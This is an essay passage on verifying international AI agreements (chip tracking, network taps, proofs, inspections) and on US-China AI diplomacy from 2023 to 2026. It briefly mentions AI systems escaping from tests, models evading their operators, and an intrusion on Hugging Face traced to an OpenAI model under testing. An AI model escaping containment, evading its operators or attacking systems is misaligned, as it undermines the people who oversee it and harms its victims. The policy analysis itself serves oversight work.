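Parties to the Montreal Protocol report how many tonnes of each restricted chemical they make. The nearest equivalent for AI is a count of chips, but companies can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists three things governments would need to know about each other: where the chips are, how people are using them, and what the AI systems trained on them can do.

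Governments could declare all this themselves, but they would want somebody else to check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research institute RAND, divides the checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country produced its declared models in the way it says, and that those models pass whatever tests the rules require. They also have to confirm that the country has declared all the work its known data centres do, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

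A government that wanted to cheat would choose the kind of violation that inspectors were least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations in three of their tasks but only 30% of hidden data centres. Raising the 90% to 99% with better equipment would make no difference to a government building a hidden data centre, which would still have a 30% chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects large enough to use thousands of advanced chips for months. Checking smaller projects would be much more intrusive and might even extend to people's home computers. They also leave open whether the rules would make anyone safer. Inspectors might correctly report that a model had passed a test of its knowledge of biological weapons, even though the test measured the danger poorly.

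### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chip supply records are an obvious place to start because so few companies make advanced chips. An agency could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. This would reveal companies' customers and sales, but it would be less intrusive than inspecting data centres. The companies already have such records, but an agreement would have to require them to share the records and let others check them.

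*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, argues that governments would also have to find the chips that companies had already bought. The danger depends on how many chips go uncounted, so it would not shrink just because new chips outnumbered the old ones.

If the world has computing power equal to 10 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, and inspectors miss 1% of it, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s goes uncounted. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier development in early 2025 used close to hundreds of thousands. If the world's stock then doubles and inspectors count every new chip, the share they have missed falls to 0.5%, but the same 100,000 remain uncounted.

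Intelligence agencies can use satellites, intercepted messages and human sources to look for large data centres without the other side's permission. They already do this sort of work, but it is unclear how well they would do it for AI. Governments also find it hard to convince third parties with secret evidence. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding a data centre and refused to reveal how it knew, other countries might doubt the accusation because American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 turned out to be wrong.

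On-site inspectors could count the chips, watch who enters the building and examine the equipment. Scher and colleagues propose giving them continuous access at first. Governments could begin such inspections without new technology, as they did with chemical plants, but the inspections are very intrusive because a foreign inspector may learn a good deal about the site's design and security. Knowing where a data centre is also doesn't establish what it is being used for.

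### Finding out what the chips are doing

Some advanced chips have security features that check their own software when they start and can issue a signed statement of which program and model they are running. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually allow the most precise checks. But a signed statement is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, so the American and Chinese governments would have to trust each other's companies.

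*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They also tend to be impractical for running the largest models.

The alternative is to attach separate devices to existing hardware. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, describes a system that works roughly as follows:

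- Devices on the cables, called network taps, copy the data passing between machines and reduce it to hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. The inspectors get the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
- Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
- Computers from both sides, and possibly from a third party, rerun those calculations in a sealed area inside the data centre.
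- If the computers agree, both governments see a short answer in an agreed form, such as whether the operator was using an approved model.

The arrangement has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where engineers designed equipment that analyses a warhead's radiation and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result.

Random checks are effective because inspectors need to find only one violation. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those records. If the share is 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Cankaya thinks the method becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period.

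The difficulty is telling violations from faults. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a day at each of 50 data centres, and one check in 100,000 fails because of a software error or a damaged component. They will get about 180 false alarms a year. If each government treats all of them as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it ignores them, cheating becomes safer. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how much more an operator must reveal after a failed check, until both sides can decide whether it was an error or a violation.

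Rerunning a calculation may give a slightly different result, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Researchers have built prototypes that deal with this problem.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. They are mathematical proofs that a calculation took place as claimed, and they reveal nothing else about it. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, but the proofs are slow to produce for large models. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a medium-sized language model. At that speed, 1,000 checks would take one chip more than nine days. The workshop's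 participants heard that proofs fast enough for frontier models were becoming plausible "in coming years".

Power meters and similar sensors reveal much less. They can show roughly how much computing a data centre is doing, and perhaps whether it is training a model or running one. If the readings for 100,000 chips were all off by 10% in the same direction, the error would equal the output of 10,000 chips, so power readings can support other evidence but can't rule out a violation on their own. But because a meter reveals less, a government may accept one where it would refuse a device that reads its data.

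### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation. They could expose any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre that no device could find. But Baker and colleagues say nobody knows how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

If 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With ten people, it is only 10%. But people in a secret project don't behave independently, because its managers choose them for their loyalty and a government can threaten all of them at once. If the Soviet biological weapons programme employed an average of even 30,000 people, its staff worked more than 400,000 person-years before the West had a witness.

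So an agreement would need several of these methods together. The table sets out what each could contribute.

| Method | What it can establish | What the host reveals | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | How many new chips there are and who bought them | Sales and customers | Companies have the records, but an agreement would have to pool and check them |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Where large data centres probably are | Nothing by consent | In use, with unclear effectiveness for AI |
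| Inspectors on site | How many chips a site has and who can reach them | Layout, equipment and staff | Possible without new technology |
| Features built into chips | Which software and model a chip is running | Signed records from the chip | Some are on sale, but rivals couldn't rely on them |
| Network taps with rerun samples | Whether declared work explains the data on the cables | Hashes and short answers | Prototypes |
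| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how much work the chips are doing | Patterns of power use | Early tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that insiders know about | Access to staff | Usable with little preparation |

### Prototypes and preparation times

In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building a pilot that takes data from network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns samples of the chips' work. It is also studying how to wipe a machine's memory, so that inspectors could be sure the machine held no undeclared model. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* explains that the whole system has to be wiped at once, but some of the memory can't be wiped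 because it holds data such as drivers and keys.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most informative test, which has only just begun. The project will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, containing 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to confirm where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will then try to defeat it without showing Lucid their test plan in advance, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

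Lucid acknowledges that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its devices can't see undeclared chips. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which finds that the algorithms have advanced but that nearly everything else needed for a working system has not. The review rates physical security and the safe installation of network taps as not on track, and says that nobody has started testing recomputation against determined attackers. These admissions are probably reliable, because both companies want more funding for this work and so have some reason to make it sound promising.

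Estimates of how long the preparation will take vary widely, partly because they refer to different things. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers about a few months. Lucid has given itself 18 months to get several components to the pilot stage, including attacks by independent testers. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in "weeks or months", but this is a design requirement, not a forecast. Baker and colleagues give no date in their summary, but say that people will probably be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

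*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of possible agreements. The Initiative is cautiously optimistic that states could already check some agreements, and many more within a few years. It is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices in areas such as weapons, because of the political obstacles. Drones, for example, are small and may number in the thousands, and armies won't want foreigners looking inside them.

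These studies disagree more about what an agreement has to cover than about the engineering. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once. They could be this confident because their main rule is a crude ban on large training runs. Cankaya, at the same institute, thinks totals such as the amount of computing in a training run aren't enough to tell whether a country is following more detailed rules, such as a ban on certain uses. He would collect evidence of every calculation, which requires a much more elaborate system. He thinks engineers could in principle build it from off-the-shelf components, but so far it is only a design.

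David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, but that better verification tools would let them turn the data centres back on.

An inspector can confirm that a data center is drawing almost no power, but not that a busy one is only answering customers' questions. Without tools to check what a running data center is doing, a verifiable agreement would have to shut it down, and users would lose everything AI does for them. In late 2026, that includes much of the world's programming and a growing share of its research. Two governments in a panic might accept that loss for a few weeks, but probably not for years.

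### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to put these pieces together. They wrote it to show what governments could do if they accepted the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country, and the halt would last for decades if necessary.

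The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, low enough to have banned the training of both GPT-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking. People could keep using the AI systems they already had.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. At a typical working speed of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the upper limit:

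10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

With 1,000 uncounted chips it would take 23 days. The draft therefore depends heavily on finding nearly all the chips.

The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make it impossible to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

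Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that a government could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse in every way that matters, including the risk of abuse of power, because a handful of people could end up controlling the superintelligence. A reader who thinks superintelligence is far off, or fairly safe, will find the agreement's harms and risks much too great to accept.

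They don't expect governments to sign the full agreement soon, so they propose building it in stages. States would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then accept more burdensome restrictions as their leaders became more worried. The full agreement, with its ban, inspectors and limits on research, would come last.

This order avoids part of the problem Baruch faced in 1946, when each side wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. Exchanging lists of large data centres doesn't require anyone to stop building them. But the lists would also help anyone planning an attack, and the early stages would do little to slow AI down. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that chips will spread and secret projects may begin if governments delay, and a staged agreement gives those problems time to grow.

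### How long the limits would work

The most serious doubt about any limit on computing power is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

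The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they slowed progress so that the computing needed fell only 1.2-fold each year, the limit wouldn't reach a single chip for about 15 years. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery, or an approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

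The estimate of a threefold fall also predates AI speeding up its own development. If AI systems now find better algorithms faster than people did, the limits will become ineffective sooner. AI could also make forbidden research harder to detect. A project that once needed hundreds of scientists might need ten people and many AI agents, which would give inspectors information only if somebody had set them up to do so. The draft's interviews depend on the number of people with the right skills, which matters less as AI takes over their work.

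A trained model is easy to copy and runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, and nobody can recall it once people around the world have downloaded it. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model, since they would otherwise have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it. This is a strong argument for acting early if one accepts their view of the danger. An agreement signed too late would also need much more intrusive checks than the one they drafted.

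Good verification wouldn't prevent a country from openly leaving. The draft agreement lets countries keep their chips, so a country that left could start training at once. Scher and colleagues considered an agreement that would destroy existing chips and the factories that make them, which might give the remaining countries a decade or more to respond. They rejected it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely instead on early detection and a strong reaction, possibly including disrupting the departing country's project.

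An agreement could be useful despite these doubts. If an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei thinks, then a limit that reliably delays superintelligence by three years is very valuable. It is much less valuable if the research takes decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it may.

### Safety work that rivals could share

Governments that won't accept inspectors might still let their scientists work together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether cooperation in an area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They conclude that verification research and work on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

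Verification research does well by these standards. A better network tap doesn't make anyone's AI more capable, and engineers can test one on a model that is already public. Both sides would have to examine the design before trusting it, so keeping it secret from the rival would defeat the purpose. The research still carries some risk, because people who help test a device also learn what it misses.

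Shared protocols might cover how a laboratory should respond when an AI system escapes from a test, or what it should record so that others can work out what happened. These could be useful without revealing how the system works. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain information that would help someone make one. This is the difficulty Sheehan described.

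A good precedent for joint work on verification is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests but had never ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how well anyone could measure the explosions. The treaty took effect in 1990. Amodo mentions the experiment as a model for AI, and a modest version would be easy to arrange. American and Chinese engineers could fit the same devices to a small cluster in a third country and try to defeat them.

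Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November. The paper discusses how to turn the aims of an agreement into claims that somebody can check. It groups the methods into those that rely on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones both sides accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

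### Starting before governments agree

Suppose reliable tools for checking an AI agreement take three years to develop, and a frightening accident makes both governments willing to sign one, but their willingness lasts only a year. If engineers start after the accident, the tools will be ready two years too late. The governments would have to choose between an agreement they can't check properly, a general shutdown and no agreement.

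Preparing early could be worthwhile even if such an opening is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one in the next five years, and that having the tools ready would raise the chance of a successful agreement from 10% to 30%. Preparation then adds four percentage points to the chance of an agreement:

0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04

If success is worth 100, as in the earlier examples, this is worth 4, so the work is worth doing unless it costs more than that. These numbers are invented, but the cost is probably small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that the field was still a small group of engineers.

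The money might be wasted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that MIRI summarised, notes that cooperation may not be necessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls and very strong security for its model weights. Engineers could also build the wrong verification tools, because nobody has told them what an agreement would say. Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most to them.

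One way to reduce that risk is to begin with tools that would be useful under many different rules, such as a way to prove which model a computer is running. This would help enforce a ban on unapproved models, and it would also let a customer or an auditor confirm that a company was running the version that outsiders had tested. Such work can go ahead without any diplomacy. According to the workshop's summary, companies have their own reasons to want this tool, such as detecting tampering by employees, and Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype.

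Other preparations need a government, which could require chip companies to keep records that inspectors could later use. Each year without such records adds to the number of chips that someone would have to track down. A government could also require new data centres to leave room for monitoring equipment, which is presumably cheaper than rebuilding them later. The United States could do both without needing anything from China or slowing any training runs.

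## What AI diplomacy has produced, 2023 to 2026

Governments have been negotiating about AI since 2023, mostly without such preparation. They have opened talks, signed declarations and promised each other a hotline, but the United States and China have not agreed to build or train less of anything. This record is the most direct evidence we have about feasibility, but it is easy to misread because in most of these talks nobody asked either government for much.

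### The summits since Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, over the objections of some British politicians. The United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
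|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on setting thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |

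The two texts that both countries signed required very little of them. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it contained no limits, and Vice President Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. The United States did sign in New Delhi, though the head of its delegation said the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

The Seoul summit also produced promises from companies, which are easier to check. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit. Each policy was to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Four more companies joined later. When METR reviewed the policies in 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one.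 That is better than many sceptics would have guessed, but each company set its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise the eight that hadn't published a policy.

The most useful result of Bletchley was probably a regular scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from about 30 countries, including China. If Chatham House is right that agreements need a shared assessment of the danger, this report could help provide one.

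International support for the declarations made at military AI summits has declined. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a longer text, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that summit's text, and neither the United States nor China did.

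The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it. The treaty requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, but it exempts national security, and China has not joined.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

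In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel can summarise evidence but not prescribe policy. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

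Within two years, the United States went from sponsoring UN resolutions on AI to voting against a list of scientists, even though the technology had become more dangerous. The obvious explanation is the 2024 election. Some cooperation that looks infeasible in 2026 may therefore be feasible under a later administration, although that administration could just as easily undo whatever this one signs.

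### The American and Chinese talks of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides were mismatched. The Americans sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Americans wanted to discuss military uses of AI, but the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

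The talks were a fairly poor test of whether the two countries could agree on anything, because nobody proposed a text and many participants weren't equipped to discuss the other side's subject.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement, so it is their clearest joint statement on AI. The commitment required little of either government, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, and there was no sign that either leader wanted to hand a launch decision to a machine. It includes no way to check compliance, and it does not cover the systems that detect an attack and advise a president, where AI could do great harm without making the final decision.

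### What the laboratories asked for

The pressure for something more ambitious came from the leading laboratories, whose employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

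The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one.

Nolan also describes how the administration had held back American models over the previous two months. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The rules were opaque, and they restricted the release of models but not their training. Still, the administration had shown that it could stop a product launch when it was worried enough, despite saying it wouldn't burden the AI industry.

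Amodei's essay of 12 September went further by calling for slower development. Altman and Musk publicly supported it within days, though it is less clear what they were supporting. In a television interview the next day, the host asked Amodei whether the three men had a concrete plan. 龙 recounts that he thanked his competitors and returned to the steps in his essay, starting with outside evaluators. He suggested that the evaluators could help set a maximum pace for development by telling the companies how fast a pace evaluators could keep up with.

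He also recalled that when California proposed a law in 2025 that mostly required companies to disclose their safety plans, Anthropic was the only company to support it openly. If that is a fair account, the industry's attitude changed a lot in a year. It is also a reason for some caution, since a company can endorse an essay more easily than a bill with penalties.

Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Their reaction is understandable, because the essay also asked Washington to keep its best chips and chip-making machines from China, and to stop smuggling and Chinese use of data centres in other countries. Nobody has offered a slowdown without the chip controls, so the reaction is weak evidence about how Beijing would treat one.

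### The Washington summit

Official talks restarted in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Specialists commenting in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve, and little happened over the summer.

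The officials who eventually met were mostly trade negotiators. In Fudan University's view, this was a practical choice, since the trade teams already met often and had a working relationship, whereas the 2024 talks had relied on diplomats and scientists. The drawback is that a negotiator responsible for soybeans, tariffs and AI can trade concessions on one for concessions on another, and safety may come to look like a favour one side does the other. The teams discussed AI during their economic consultations on the weekend before the September summit and called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

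Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account of the results on 26 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement. The two governments' accounts agree on the main points but differ on the details.

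| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication mechanism |
| Testing models before release | Expected on the agenda, according to the Treasury Secretary | Not listed |
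| Human control of important decisions | Expected on the agenda, according to the Treasury Secretary | Not listed |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. This could make it harder for a later agreement to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary AI, because the two governments would already be using the same word for both.

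Neither government has explained how the incident channel will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at once that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

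Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 that specified the cable route and teleprinters for their hotline, and the line was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. In early December 2026, ten weeks after the Washington summit, the public still didn't know whether the AI channel was working.

However, the 1963 memorandum didn't define an emergency either, so leaders could send whatever they thought was urgent. The superpowers agreed only in 1971 to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A channel without thresholds can therefore be a reasonable start, if the other side answers. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

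The July attack on Hugging Face shows another gap. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington wouldn't have known in those first days that an American model was responsible, so only Beijing would have had a reason to call. The channel therefore has to let the victim's government ask whether an attack came from the other country's model and get a prompt answer. For that, each government needs a way to question its own laboratories within hours.

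### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the US and China to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

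Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement, if real, would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

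But Bessent's two phrases describe different promises. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences shooting down a missile, and both countries build systems that do these things with little or no human input. A rule about major operations would restrict almost nothing that either country does today, since generals still decide when to start a war. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has said how the pledge would work.

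It also isn't certain that China made the pledge. In the foreign ministry's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation. The account describes no specific agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The evidence for the pledge is an American official's television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment.

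Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails on AI, but that they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it apart from the summit, and Yonhap had read the September fact sheet as referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself. The two countries kept their promise if a conversation between the presidents counts as the dialogue, but there is no public sign of a meeting between officials who know how to test a model. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), and they expected to meet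 again in Miami in mid-December.

### Chips, rules and distrust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent defended the restrictions, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A spying allegation connected with Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called a smear, had also increased tensions.

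China went ahead with the meeting anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over a dispute about Taiwan, so its willingness to keep talking about AI in November 2026 suggests that it doesn't require relief from chip controls before every conversation. But it doesn't show that China would sign a limit on AI while the controls remained.

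Trump's position is a larger obstacle to a global agreement. On the day he met Xi, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

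These statements are compatible with a hotline, and even a few rules that Washington and Beijing write for themselves, but are hard to reconcile with inspectors or an international agency. Trump has changed his mind about China before. He escalated a trade war in 2025 and then hosted a state visit in 2026, so his present view is a poor guide to what he would do after a serious accident. But anyone planning for the next two years has to assume that he means what he has said.

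### China's reply to a proposed pause

On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it would join the verifiable global pause that Amodei had just endorsed. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China had noted the remarks. She said governments should judge carefully how far to regulate and should improve their measures against loss of control. She added that China supported detailed discussion and practical cooperation on AI safety at the United Nations and similar bodies, leading to a global framework with broad consensus (Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026)). Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) summarised this as a call for global regulation.

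Mao neither accepted nor rejected the pause. She was unlikely to do either, since the proposal came from the head of a foreign company whose government opposes a pause. The next day, replying to reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead, she criticised attempts to "seek absolute advantage and technological monopoly", according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026).

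China has supported global AI rules for several years. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference there in July 2026. Sceptics can easily explain this support, because a country that is behind gains from rules that would bind the leader, and from a UN process in which it can present itself as the champion of poorer countries. China also gives up nothing by taking this position while the United States refuses to negotiate in the UN process.

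But Singer's account of Chinese researchers testing for the same dangers as their American counterparts is one sign of real concern. Singer and Sheehan argued in a 2025 Carnegie paper that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, with officials tightening control when they feel confident about the technology and the economy, and loosening it when they worry about falling behind. If they are right, both explanations can be true at different times. It would also mean that American chip controls make Beijing less cautious about AI, at least while officials think the controls are working.

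Mao's answer doesn't settle this, because a cynical government and a worried one would both have given it. The response to a specific proposal would reveal more. For instance, Washington could offer to share reports of incidents in which models evade their operators, without conditions on which forum adopts the rules. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

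For now, both governments can appear more willing to cooperate than they are. China is calling for a global framework, which the United States has ruled out. The United States is holding bilateral talks with China, but China barely acknowledges their contents.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other part of military AI. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already banned blinding lasers, put the subject on their agenda in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding, according to a report in The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and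 Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons needed only 20 months to produce its ban on blinding lasers. But its members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the work, as in the talks on biological weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, but Russia voted against and can block any agreement in the convention's talks in Geneva.

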